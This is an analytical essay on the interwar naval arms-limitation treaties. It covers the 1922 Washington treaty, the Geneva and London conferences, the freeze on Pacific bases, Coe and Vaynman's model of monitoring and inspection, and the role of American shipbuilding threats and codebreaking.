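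The naval treaty may have made these fears worse. In a letter included in the U.S. State Department's telegram *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Shanghai (Cunningham)*, Stimson argued that the Washington agreements all depended on one another. He wrote that the United States had given up its lead in battleships and left Guam and the Philippines without further fortification partly because the Nine-Power Treaty protected China. If he was right, the bargain was flawed, because the American concession weakened the navy that would have had to enforce Japan's promise under that treaty.

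The dates count against Stimson's version of the bargain. The naval treaty came into force on 17 August 1923 and gave the navies eighteen months, until February 1925, to finish scrapping their condemned ships. The Nine-Power Treaty did not come into force until 5 August 1925, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between The Nine Powers Concerning China* (1922). A government that saw itself as giving up battleships in return for China's protection would hardly have destroyed them before that protection took effect. Hughes had in any case accepted the freeze on bases because he expected Congress to refuse the money. Stimson was probably describing a link he wanted to establish in 1932, to warn Japan that it could not discard one treaty and keep the benefits of the rest. He did not follow up the warning by asking for a conference on the naval limits.

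The League's Assembly adopted the policy of non-recognition on 11 March, though it based its resolution on its own Covenant and the Pact of Paris. Japan signed an armistice at Shanghai in May and withdrew its troops by the end of the month. Japan set up a puppet state, Manchukuo, in Manchuria and formally recognized it in September. A League commission under Lord Lytton found that the new state violated China's territorial integrity, and therefore the Nine-Power Treaty. When the League accepted the report in 1933, Japan's delegation walked out. Foreign pressure achieved nothing in Manchuria, but it may have helped at Shanghai, where British and American consuls had arranged an early truce and Japan wanted less.

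*Japanese Invasion of China* (2012) concludes that the crisis showed the futility of the decade's agreements on peace, nonaggression and disarmament against a power determined to advance. This is fair for the promises about China but too sweeping for the naval limits, since Japan began no new battleship until 1937, after those limits had expired. Another U.S. State Department *List of Papers* records that even in January 1932, when Britain would not copy Stimson's note to Japan, the British ambassador sent Washington a memorandum agreeing with American views on naval disarmament. Naval cooperation could evidently continue after the political agreements had failed. This weakens the view that those agreements sustained it, at least over a few years.

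### What changed between Geneva and London?

Contact between leaders before a conference had a better record than treaty clauses. In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the naval powers to Geneva with little political preparation, and the conference broke down over cruisers. Britain said it needed seventy cruisers to protect its sea routes and wanted most of them to be small. The United States wanted a low limit on total tonnage and freedom to build large cruisers with 8-inch guns, because it had few bases where small ships could refuel. Neither government had decided beforehand what it would concede.

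Politicians began the talks that led to the London conference. Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald prime minister of a Labour government that June. Hoover's representatives proposed a "yardstick", a formula for comparing cruisers of different sizes, ages and guns. Over the summer MacDonald negotiated with the American ambassador, Charles Dawes, and reduced the British requirement from seventy cruisers to fifty. In October he became the first serving British prime minister to visit the United States, where he talked with Hoover at the president's camp in Virginia. By the time the conference met in January 1930, the two governments' positions differed by about three American heavy cruisers.

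The result was a trade rather than strict equality. The United States could have eighteen heavy cruisers to Britain's fifteen, while Britain got about 15,500 tons more in cruisers overall. Naval officers could have worked out such an exchange at Geneva, but they had no authority to decide that fifty British cruisers were enough. That decision depended on how likely war was, and admirals have good reason to be pessimistic about that. Fanning (1994) notes in *Peace and Disarmament* that politicians often understood the technical arguments poorly, but had to interpret them, accept or change them, and then defend the outcome against critics at home and other countries' experts.

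Fanning also thinks that Geneva, though it failed, helped prepare the agreement in London. Each government did learn exactly what the other objected to. But two years of bad feeling followed, during which Congress authorized fifteen more heavy cruisers. A realist would say that this program, rather than MacDonald's visit, persuaded Britain to settle.

Shared poverty is a less convincing explanation. MacDonald had accepted fifty cruisers and finished his visit to Washington before the stock market crashed at the end of October 1929. If slumps produced arms control, it should have peaked after 1930, but Fanning observes that more and more countries lost interest in disarmament as the Depression deepened.

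A naval conference can succeed without leaders meeting first, as the Washington Conference did. Hughes worked out his proposals with a small group of advisers and, as The National Interest recounts, kept them secret until he stood up to speak. At both the Washington and London conferences, civilians controlled the numbers. Hughes, with Harding's support, refused to let opponents inside the government derail his plan. MacDonald overruled the Admiralty on the number of cruisers, and the advance talks in 1929 were useful mainly because they let him do so before the London conference opened.

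At the London conference, Britain and the United States reached agreement after settling most of their dispute in advance. France and Italy had not settled theirs, and when Italy demanded parity and France refused, both stayed outside the new caps. Japan had taken a smaller part in the preliminary talks than the two English-speaking powers and arrived to find them largely agreed on what it should have, which shows how contact that reassures two navies can make a third more suspicious.

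### How did the freeze on bases protect each side?

Article XIX probably did more for security than any promise to talk. It banned new fortifications and naval bases in the listed territories, increases in their coast defenses, and improvements to their facilities for repairing and maintaining ships. The ban on better repair facilities was very important because a fleet that crosses an ocean arrives with worn engines, fouled hulls and less fuel, and after a battle it needs dry docks. Without docks at Manila or Guam, a damaged American battleship might have had to return to Hawaii.

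The freeze also applied to Japan's outer islands, including the Kuriles, the Bonins, the Ryukyus and Formosa, and to the American Aleutians. It did not apply to the three navies' home bases.

A rough calculation shows why the freeze mattered so much to the ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet loses a tenth of its original fighting power for every thousand nautical miles it steams from a proper base. Tokyo is about 3,400 miles from Hawaii and 1,400 from Guam.

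- An American fleet of strength 10 coming from Hawaii would reach Japan with a strength of 6.6. Japan, at 60 percent, would meet it with 6, and at 70 percent with 7.
- With a major base on Guam, the same American fleet would arrive with 8.6.
- A Japanese fleet of strength 6 that attacked Hawaii would arrive with about 4 and meet 10.

On these invented numbers, a Japan with 60 percent of American strength could nearly hold its own near home as long as Guam had no base, but it had no realistic chance of winning near Hawaii. A base on Guam would have destroyed that balance. This helps explain why Katō wanted the freeze in return for accepting 60 percent, and why other Japanese officers thought the missing 10 percent would decide whether Japan won or lost.

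Article XIX protected homelands better than colonies. Fanning notes that only another country's sea power could threaten American security, and that Americans felt this threat most in the Philippines. The article made California no less safe, but it left the Philippines a good deal less safe because they became harder to defend while remaining within easy reach of Japan's home bases.

### Do war plans and budgets show less fear?

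Japanese and American war plans show little sign of friendship. Japan revised its defense policy in 1923, a year after signing the treaties, and named the United States as its main potential enemy. In 1924 the American army and navy adopted a joint plan for war with Japan, which called for the fleet to cross the Pacific to Manila. Because of the freeze, American planners had to consider bringing repair equipment or capturing islands on the way. That would have slowed the war, providing some protection against a surprise attack, but the planners never stopped preparing for war with Japan.

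But such plans are poor evidence of what governments feared, because staff officers plan for unlikely wars as well as likely ones. In 1930, the year of the London treaty, the United States also approved a plan for war with the British Empire, and no one takes this as proof that Hoover expected such a war.

Budgets are better evidence, because budget decisions have consequences for the politicians who make them. Japan's naval spending fell by about half in the years after 1921. Takahashi Korekiyo, prime minister at the time of the conference, told the Japanese parliament that because of it "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus for the future". In Britain, Winston Churchill pressed for lower naval spending as chancellor of the exchequer from 1924 to 1929. He wrote to the prime minister in December 1924 that he saw no real chance of war with Japan in their lifetime.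 The Admiralty disagreed, and wanted more cruisers and a base at Singapore. Fear therefore declined, but much more among finance ministers than among admirals.

Besides the treaties, possible causes include the width of the Pacific, war-weariness after the First World War, and the high cost of battleships. Hoffman argues that thrift and pacifism, rather than security, drove British and American defense spending in the 1920s, and that the two navies would have been no larger without treaties.

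Distance can't be the whole explanation, because Japan and the United States raced to build battleships between 1916 and 1921 despite the Pacific between them. Cost explains why Japan and Britain stopped in 1922, but it explains less of American behavior later in the decade, when the economy was booming and the Treasury ran surpluses. Congress could have paid for more ships but did not think it needed them. It had been almost as unwilling to build them in 1919 and 1920, before any treaty, so its lack of fear owed more to temperament and geography than to anything Hughes had negotiated.

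The treaties made the biggest difference to Japan, which faced a specific danger because the United States had more than a dozen huge capital ships under construction or on order. Under the 1922 treaty, the United States scrapped most of them, which reassured Japan without requiring it to trust anyone's intentions. The freeze on bases offered similar reassurance, although realists have good evidence that it prevented little. Early in 1939, two years after the freeze lapsed, the House of Representatives still refused to pay for improving the harbor at Guam.

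Japanese leaders in 1922 could not be sure that Congress would leave Guam unfortified. Congress had just paid for the largest naval program in American history, and it might have changed its mind again. The treaty gave Japan an American promise not to fortify the island until at least the end of 1936, so its leaders no longer had to guess what Congress would do. That was worth something to a cautious government, even if the Americans would not have fortified Guam anyway. Japan gave up the promise in 1934 when it gave notice that it would end the treaty, since ending the ratio also freed the United States to build on Guam. By then Japan's naval leaders either doubted that Congress would ever do so or cared more about escaping the ratio.

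## Why could battleships be limited when most other arms could not?

The powers signed naval treaties that gave no government the right to enter another's dockyards. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces between the wars, but never reached a general agreement on either. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the difference to what was needed to detect cheating. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, but checking an army or an air force required inspectors. Monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

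Coe and Vaynman agree partly with each school. Like realists, they assume that states have conflicting aims, arm to get their way and can't rely on promises. But they don't think the fear of cheating is enough to explain why arms control is rare, because a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side monitor it. Like institutionalists, they treat information as a remedy for mistrust, but they add that it can be dangerous to hand over, so a demand for more of it can prevent an agreement. They disagree with Dodge about aggressive governments. In their view, it doesn't matter whether a rival is a revisionist power if monitoring is good enough to catch any cheating in time to respond.

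### How does the model work?

The model has two states: A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. They divide a disputed good worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. At the start of a period, A either takes a costly action against B, such as a war or an arms race, or offers B a share of the good. B decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can still spend money on arming in secret. If the attempt succeeds, both states learn that B is stronger, and A has to offer it more from then on. If it fails, A may find out that B tried.

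Without a deal, B arms because strength brings better offers. A then fights, builds its own weapons or tolerates B's arming, all of which waste resources. A deal avoids this waste. B promises not to arm, and in return A promises B a larger share than it would otherwise get. If A catches B arming, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal.

The danger is that B will take the larger share and arm anyway. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal without inspections is possible if, and only if:

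δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ, a number below 1, is how much a state values the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret spending succeeds in arming B.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, using only its own spies and other means that don't need B's help.
- k is what one period's attempt costs B.
- W is the value B could expect from a conflict once it had newly armed.
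- V is the value B could expect if A caught it and the deal ended.
- S is the surplus, or what the two states gain together by having a deal. It equals the value of the good over all periods, 1/(1 − δ), minus what both would get without a deal.

The right side is B's temptation, the likely gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is what B risks by trying to arm. A can reward B with at most S, because A would do better with no deal if it gave more. B loses this reward if it succeeds in arming, because success is visible, or if it fails and A detects the attempt.

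An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on detection. Let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 0.35 and W − V = 3. The temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.235. B risks 0.95 × 0.35 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.235 when τ is about 0.67.

| Weapon | Chance of detection (τ) | What B risks | B's temptation | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 0.8 | 0.273 | 0.235 | Yes |
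| Easily hidden weapon | 0.2 | 0.093 | 0.235 | No |

The surplus of 0.35 is roughly what B would spend on average if A let it keep trying until it succeeded. Battleships were probably easier to limit than the example suggests, because success in the model depends on luck in each period. A real battleship needed several years of work before it was usable, and its builder would have had to hide it throughout. The chance of keeping a secret for three years is less than 1 percent if the chance of detection is 0.8 a year, and about 50 percent if it is 0.2.

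Detection also matters less when a state would gain little by cheating. If W − V were 1 in the example instead of 3, a detection chance of about 4 percent would be enough. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because one hidden bomb matters more when nobody is supposed to have any. The 1922 treaty had the same advantage, because a secret battleship would have given Japan ten ships of the largest size instead of nine, against fifteen for the United States.

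### Why don't inspections solve the problem?

If A's spies aren't good enough, B can raise the chance of detection by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that, if inspectors learned nothing else of military value, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their proof assumes that a period is short, so B can do little arming before A reacts. Without this assumption the result can fail, and inspections can't preserve a limit on a weapon that a state can finish before anyone can respond. If λ is 0.2 in the example and the other numbers stay the same, the temptation rises to 0.52, while even certain detection puts only 0.33 at risk.

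The trade-off arises because inspectors also learn other things. Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programs and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams. Iraq therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even when it had no weapons to hide, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

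A deal with inspections must therefore meet a second condition. There must be enough value to satisfy both A, which could use what it has learned to attack or outbuild B, and B, which could expel the inspectors and start arming. With the invented numbers, the deal fails if inspections raise A's prospects in a conflict by more than about 0.1 above what A would have with no deal, a narrow margin when the good is worth 20 over all periods.

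How many military secrets inspections expose depends partly on where inspectors have to go. Inspectors checking a ban on making nuclear material visit a few large plants, whereas those checking a ban on turning the material into bombs might have to search many military bases. Inspections also expose less in a state with a free press and civilian-owned factories, because outsiders already know more about it. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect open societies to reach arms agreements more easily with one another than with closed ones, whether or not democracies are more honest.

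### Do the interwar records fit?

Officials were confident that they could monitor battleships from outside a country. A British official wrote in 1921 that the Admiralty would soon hear about any new battleship. The French thought a country could hardly lay a keel without the world knowing. In a 1932 paper, the Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or establishing the size of their guns. It conceded that spies would miss a small excess of tonnage but thought they would readily detect a large one. This confidence proved excessive once Germany began falsifying its ships' tonnage.

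The overweight ships pose another problem for the model, in which a deal either deters all arming or doesn't exist. Several navies cheated on the size of their ships while the limits on numbers held. Coe and Vaynman answer that governments regarded small tonnage violations as marginal. They are probably right about the extra weight in a Japanese heavy cruiser, since few governments would have restarted a battleship race over it.

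Armies and air forces drew on resources that countries had anyway, such as young men, trucks and airliners. British officials noted in 1921 that conscription gave France a ready supply of skilled mechanics to draft into its air force in an emergency. Kaufman found that American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they thought nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use the term distinguishability for how easily people can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. People can easily tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones, and an AI model may be harder still to classify. Governments could have made cheating on land forces easier to see by banning all motor vehicles, a possibility Coe and Vaynman mention, but that would have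 meant giving up civilian trucks and cars too.

Inspections might have worked, since British and French officials thought Allied supervision of Germany's disarmament had been effective while it lasted. But Germany had been defeated and couldn't refuse inspectors, while the victors were reluctant to accept them. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only because other countries didn't know. The minister in charge of the navy spoke in 1933 of the "bareness of the cupboard". American negotiators feared that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines from inspection visits.

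The American fear fits the model exactly, but the British one fits less well. In the model, the inspected state fears that an enemy will use the secrets it learns through inspection. Britain feared losing the confidence of an ally, France, which it had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend against German attack. British ministers had a good reason to refuse inspection, because they thought inspectors would show France how little that promise was worth.

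### The inspection dispute at the League's disarmament talks

The League of Nations' World Disarmament Conference opened in February 1932, after six years of preparation, and adjourned for the last time in June 1934. Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance to inspection for the failure of attempts at general disarmament. The sequence of events in Davies's *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (2004) doesn't support that explanation for the final breakdown.

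France first demanded security guarantees from Britain and the United States, but neither would give them. It gradually dropped that demand and relied on inspection instead. In March 1933, the British prime minister, MacDonald, presented a draft treaty that would have created a permanent commission to supervise disarmament and given France and Germany home armies of 200,000 men each. Édouard Daladier, the French prime minister, wanted to see supervision working before France made any serious reductions. According to a United Press Association report from that June, he insisted on automatic international control and a probationary period of three or four years first.

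The Northern Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in September 1933 that the British armed services objected to a French plan for inspections every six months. But another press report that month, *Powers' Arms*, said that Britain was understood to have accepted inspection and the trial period, provided that France made a definite commitment to disarm once the trial had succeeded. Davies dates the formal British agreement to 22 September. Germany walked out of the disarmament talks on 14 October.

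Germany's stated grievance was unequal treatment. Major-General Temperley, a British officer who wrote a well-known account of the conference, compared the trial period to releasing a convict on probation. Hitler then proposed an army of 300,000 and an air force half the size of France's, with an international commission to supervise both. He may not have meant it, but the offer makes it hard to argue that Germany's objection was to supervision. France did not lack information either. French intelligence had a file on Germany's secret rearmament before the conference began, and in April 1934 the French foreign minister cited Germany's own defense budget as his reason for ending negotiations. Inspectors could have reassured France if it had still thought Germany might be complying, but by 1934 it had good evidence that Germany wasn't.

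A defender of Coe and Vaynman could doubt that Britain meant what it agreed to. The remark about the bare cupboard dates from June 1933, only three months before Britain accepted inspections, and Britain gave way under American pressure. Davies quotes Foreign Office officials who called MacDonald's draft "simply a demonstration for internal consumption". Governments sometimes propose inspections expecting another government to refuse, as Coe and Vaynman describe the United States doing with the Soviet Union during the Cold War in their online appendix. But they show nothing similar for Britain in September 1933, and its later proposals suggest that it was sincere. A British memorandum of January 1934, in the League of Nations' *Documents concerning the Date of the Resumption of the Work* (1934), still called for "permanent and automatic supervision" of military training outside the army.

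That July, a member of parliament asked the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, whether any government had refused to accept supervision. Simon replied that no government had explicitly rejected the principle, but that there had been no general agreement on any form of it (Hansard, 1934). Privately held fears of inspection could explain this, but so could disagreements on other questions. Britain would not give up bombing as a way of policing its empire, Germany demanded equal rights, and France could not get the guarantees it wanted. The trade-off was a real obstacle, but the conference broke down over how quickly Germany could rearm.

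### Is visibility enough?

Cruisers show that visibility alone was not enough for a deal. A cruiser was nearly as hard to hide as a battleship, yet the three largest navies did not limit cruiser tonnage until 1930. They did so without inspectors, when cruisers were about as visible as they had been in 1922. If a deal required only outside monitoring, as Coe and Vaynman's result implies, cruiser limits should have come sooner.

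The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and prospects, so the two always agree on terms when a deal would benefit both. It therefore leaves out disputes like the one at Geneva in 1927, where Britain and the United States failed to agree on terms even though a deal would have benefited both. Visibility was probably necessary for the naval limits, but it did not produce them.

Battleships may have come first because limiting the most expensive ships saved the most money, which means a larger surplus in the model's terms. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues more broadly that governments have usually sought agreements that reduce arms, make war less likely and give them an advantage over rivals, all at once. The battleship limits could do all three. Both explanations are compatible with Coe and Vaynman's, because a government can count on these benefits only if it believes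 it can catch cheats.

Coe and Vaynman reject the idea that governments chose to limit battleships because they were offensive weapons. They searched British and American records and found little sign that governments chose which arms to limit on this basis. Negotiators discussed the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but each country argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive. The finding concerns only the choice of weapons, so it doesn't rule out a defensive purpose for the freeze on Pacific bases.

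The theory can be tested against the Cold War, when visibility did change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, to be checked by inspectors, and the talks failed. A few years later American satellites could count Soviet missile launchers, and the two countries agreed to limit launchers without inspections. This is better evidence for the theory than anything from the 1920s, but it is not conclusive. According to the appendix, the Soviet Union also opposed the 1964 freeze because the freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

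Visibility explains the end of the naval treaties less well, since foreign observers could see a battleship under construction in 1936 about as well as in 1922. The model allows a deal to collapse for other reasons. In the invented example, with the chance of detection still at 0.8, the deal fails if the gain from arming rises from 3 to 3.5, or if the surplus falls from 0.35 to 0.30. Perhaps Japanese leaders came to expect more from a larger fleet, or to value the savings less. But nobody can measure these quantities for 1922 or 1934, and anyone who adjusts them afterward can make the model fit either outcome. Coe and Vaynman say in a footnote that political changes in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon the treaties, and their theory doesn't explain those changes.

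Japan also left in a way the model doesn't anticipate. A state that gains by arming should arm secretly for as long as it can while still benefiting from the deal. Japan instead announced its exit two years ahead, which gave its rivals time to plan new battleships. Good monitoring can deter a government from secretly breaking a treaty, but it gives that government no reason to renew one it no longer wants. Weisiger (2024) makes a similar point about present-day arms control in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. He thinks people should ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce any agreement.

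## Did the threat to build more ships win the 1922 agreement?

In November 1921 American shipyards were building fifteen capital ships, and Hughes opened the Washington Conference by offering to scrap all of them. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer 2023) argues that Britain and Japan came to terms partly because they feared what the United States would build if they refused. It concludes that major breakthroughs in arms control have depended on rivals' fear of American power. If that is right, the 1922 treaty is good evidence for realism. The competing explanation is that all three governments were short of money and would have stopped building even without the threat.

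### How does an unfinished ship become a bargaining chip?

A government uses a weapons program as a bargaining chip when it starts, continues or threatens the program partly to trade it away. For this to work, the rival must believe the program will go ahead and find it expensive to match, and the government must want the deal more than the weapons. These conditions are hard to meet together because a government that badly needs a ship won't trade it, but a rival won't feel threatened if the government would gladly give the ship up.

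A partly built battleship avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a ship costs $30 million and the yard has done 70 percent of the work. A legislature may well vote the remaining $9 million to avoid wasting the $21 million already spent, while a rival starting a new ship to match it must spend the full $30 million. Yet scrapping the unfinished ship still saves its owner $9 million, plus the crew's pay and the fuel for as long as it would have served. Once the ship joins the fleet, most of that saving is gone and the admirals will fight to keep the ship.

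A law of August 1916 authorized the American ships, ten battleships and six battlecruisers. In his chapter of the collection by Goldstein and Maurer, John H. Maurer explains that President Wilson wanted them to protect the Western Hemisphere if Germany won the First World War. If Britain won, they would give him leverage over the peace, and above all help him make Britain accept the League of Nations. So the program was partly a bargaining chip from the start, though Harding eventually traded it for something else.

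By November 1921 the yards had finished one of the sixteen ships and launched two more. In a speech printed in the US Senate's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), Hughes said that some of the remaining fifteen were from 60 to more than 80 percent complete. The United States had already spent over $330 million on the fifteen.

### What did Hughes offer, and what did he get?

Hughes asked each navy to give up its new construction and its older ships. The table compares his offer with the tonnage each navy eventually gave up, according to Krepon's count in Arms Control Wonk.

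| Capital ships to give up | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships, in Hughes's offer | 15 ships, 618,000 tons | 4 ships, 172,000 tons | 7 ships, 289,100 tons |
| Older ships, in Hughes's offer | 15 ships, 227,740 tons | 19 ships, 411,375 tons | 10 ships, 159,828 tons |
| Total offered | 845,740 tons | 583,375 tons | 448,928 tons |
| Total given up under the treaty | 771,000 tons | 591,000 tons | 415,000 tons |

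Japan was also to abandon eight ships that it had planned but not begun, which Hughes left out of the tonnage.

New ships made up almost three quarters of what the United States offered to scrap and less than a third of what it asked Britain to scrap. According to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), Britain had authorized its four new ships but not started building them. The rest of the British ships were old, and Britain had already scrapped some of them before Hughes spoke. The United States was giving up by far the most valuable ships, which is why Hughes's offer impressed people and why refusing it looked dangerous.

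Hughes wanted limits on the lighter ships too. He proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers and Japan to 270,000, with submarine and carrier limits in the same 5:5:3 ratio. The treaty dropped the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and it raised the American and British carrier limit from 80,000 tons to 135,000. The United States got its way on battleships, where it had a huge building program to trade, and largely failed elsewhere. That is what one would expect if the program won the concessions on battleships, although France also helped to block the wider limits by refusing a low ceiling on submarines.

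The hardest argument over a single ship concerned *Mutsu*. Hughes had put her on the Japanese scrapping list as a ship still under construction. The Japanese insisted that she was complete, and they were strongly attached to her because public collections had paid part of her cost. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, found two dates for her commissioning, one about when the conference opened and the other almost three weeks later. According to a mid-December press report, Papers Past's *Disarmament*, Japan accepted the ratio unconditionally, but Katō pleaded earnestly to keep the ship.

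Katō succeeded, and the other navies demanded compensation. The United States kept two of its unfinished battleships and gave up the older *Delaware* and *North Dakota*. Britain won the right to build two new 35,000-ton ships, in return for scrapping four old ones when the new ships were ready. Saving one Japanese battleship therefore added four modern ships to the rival fleets. It also raised the tonnage ceilings above Hughes's first proposal of 500,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. That proposal is probably the source of the mistaken treaty figures in some histories.

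*Mutsu* shows how quickly a ship under construction can lose its value in bargaining. If she had been a year behind schedule, like the battleships *Tosa* and *Kaga*, Japan would probably have given her up too.

### Did Britain and Japan expect to lose a race?

British ministers took the American threat to build more ships seriously. Austen Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, said there could be little doubt that the United States, with its greater resources, would outstrip Britain. The Admiralty was keener to compete, but John H. Maurer reports that even its own projections showed the Americans could stay ahead if they tried. Admiral Jellicoe had estimated in 1919 that Britain needed at least twelve new capital ships to keep up with them. He also wanted a separate Pacific fleet of sixteen to balance Japan, costing £14 million a year to run.

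Katō was just as pessimistic. Maurer and Maurer quote him as calling it "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". Hughes's figures suggest why. If both countries had finished the new ships on his lists, Japan's would have totaled about 47 percent of the American tonnage. To do better, Japan would have had to pay for the eight further ships as well, and Katō had already complained that the country's wealth wasn't growing as fast as its naval budget.

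The best evidence comes from when Japan had to decide whether to accept the American ratio. Costlow reproduces the answer Katō got when he asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo about it. They still thought 70 percent absolutely necessary, but they expected a breakdown to bring a race "far keener than at present", which Japan could not win on numbers, so they accepted less. Katō's cable to Tokyo of 1 December, which Markle summarizes, likewise predicted that Japan would end up below the 60 percent it was resisting if the conference failed. In these private messages, officials who had no reason to flatter the Americans described the threat working much as a realist would expect.

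Harding's often-quoted warning is weaker evidence. A month before the conference he told a friendly journalist, off the record, that he would talk sweetly to the other powers, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". The remark shows what Harding intended, or at least how he liked to sound, but it can't have frightened the British or Japanese governments unless somebody passed it on.

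Harding had a plan in case Britain or Japan refused the American proposal. The National Interest describes a White House dinner at which he told Henry Cabot Lodge, chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, that he felt strongly about finishing the six battlecruisers. Lodge didn't believe that either country would accept, but he thought a refusal would at least put the blame on them. Harding could then have gone back to Congress for the money with a much better case.

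### How much of the threat was bluff?

Congress had been cutting the navy since 1919, and Senator Borah's resolution for a naval conference had passed by a huge majority. Elihu Root, one of the American delegates, asked two others, Lodge and Senator Oscar Underwood, whether Congress would pay for the large fleet and fortified Pacific bases that the navy planned. According to Markle, they told him there was no chance. The treaty's text at ibiblio lists only one other American delegate, Hughes, who also thought Congress wouldn't pay for the bases. So the whole delegation was bargaining with at least some things it didn't expect Congress to fund.

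The bases were the least substantial part of the threat. Katō told Balfour on 1 December that rumors of vast American spending in Guam and the Philippines were alarming Japanese people. There was no such spending and little prospect of any, so by agreeing to freeze the bases, Hughes traded away something he would probably never have had.

The ships already under construction were a more serious threat. The senators' answer to Root concerned the navy's future plans, and a Congress unwilling to start new battleships might still have finished ones that were four-fifths built. Congress might also have changed its mind if Japan had publicly rejected a generous offer, but nobody can know, because Japan accepted. The threat to finish several of the ships then on the slipways was probably real, but a threat to keep building for ten years was doubtful.

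A threat doesn't have to be certain to work, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that Japan expects to end up with 50 percent of American strength if talks fail and Congress pays for the ships, and 75 percent if Congress balks. Let *p* be the chance that Congress pays. Let *s* be what Japan saves by not racing, measured in the percentage points of naval strength that it would give up for the money. Japan should then accept a ratio *r* if

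*r* ≥ 75 − 25*p* − *s*

- If the savings are worth nothing to Japan, it accepts 60 percent only if *p* is at least 0.6.
- If they are worth 10 points, a *p* of 0.2 is enough. With no threat at all, Japan would still refuse 60 percent but would gladly take 70.
- If they are worth 15 points or more, Japan accepts 60 percent without any threat.

The numbers are invented, but they show where the two explanations disagree. A modest wish to save money is enough to produce some agreement, but it produces one at 60 percent only if Japan wanted the savings badly enough. The naval leaders' reply to Katō suggests that Japan did not. They gave the danger of an American buildup as their reason for going below 70 percent.

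### What did the codebreakers learn?

The United States was also reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. The State and War Departments funded the Black Chamber, a codebreaking bureau run by Herbert Yardley. The U.S. Army credits it with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Decrypts reached Hughes one day to two weeks after the Japanese sent the originals.

The most valuable one was a cable from Tokyo of 28 November. It told the Japanese delegation to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain, and it gave a series of positions to fall back on:

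- 70 percent of American strength, the aim
- 65 percent
- 60 percent, with *Mutsu* kept in place of the older *Settsu* and an agreement to limit or freeze Pacific defenses
- 60 percent on Hughes's original terms, which Tokyo wanted to avoid if possible

American intelligence agencies have been proud of the conference decrypts ever since. *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (Nedved 2023) calls them the bureau's most celebrated achievement, and a history from NSA, which now does the bureau's work, claims that the United States out-negotiated Japan because of them.

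Markle is more skeptical, and the dates support him. Hughes had named his ratio on 12 November, more than two weeks before Tokyo sent the cable. On 27 November, the day before the cable, he wrote to Charles Warren, his ambassador in Tokyo, that he would stand by his original proposal. By then Warren, who talked to the prime minister, had reported that the Japanese cabinet was broadly satisfied with the American terms and would not back Katō if he took an extreme position. Hughes had learned most of what he needed from Warren.

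The outcome also suggests that Hughes didn't fully exploit the cable. He knew that Tokyo would accept his original terms as a last resort, yet he let Japan keep *Mutsu* and agreed to the freeze on bases. Japan therefore got its third choice rather than its fourth. Perhaps he thought that a humiliated Japan would make a poor partner, or that the freeze was too small a concession to refuse.

The difference between the ratios sets a rough maximum for what the codebreaking gained. Under the final American limit of 525,000 tons, 65 percent would have given Japan about 26,000 tons more than 60 percent did, or three quarters of a battleship, and 70 percent would have given it 52,500 tons more, or one and a half battleships. Hughes would surely have won some of this without the decrypts, but they probably made it easier for him to hold firm through the first two weeks of December, when the talks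 were stuck and Balfour feared that they might fail. The decrypts also showed that Tokyo was prompting Japanese newspapers to demand 70 percent, so Hughes could discount the public outcry that Katō described to him.

### Did the cruisers of 1929 work the same way?

If fear of American shipbuilding produces treaties, it should have produced others besides the 1922 agreement. The Geneva conference of 1927 failed when the United States was well behind Britain in cruisers and Congress showed little interest in catching up. In February 1929 Congress passed an act for fifteen heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier. The act was almost openly meant for bargaining, since it let the president suspend any of the ships if the powers agreed on further limits. Hoover used it that way in July by delaying three of the cruisers in response to a British cut. The London treaty followed in April 1930.

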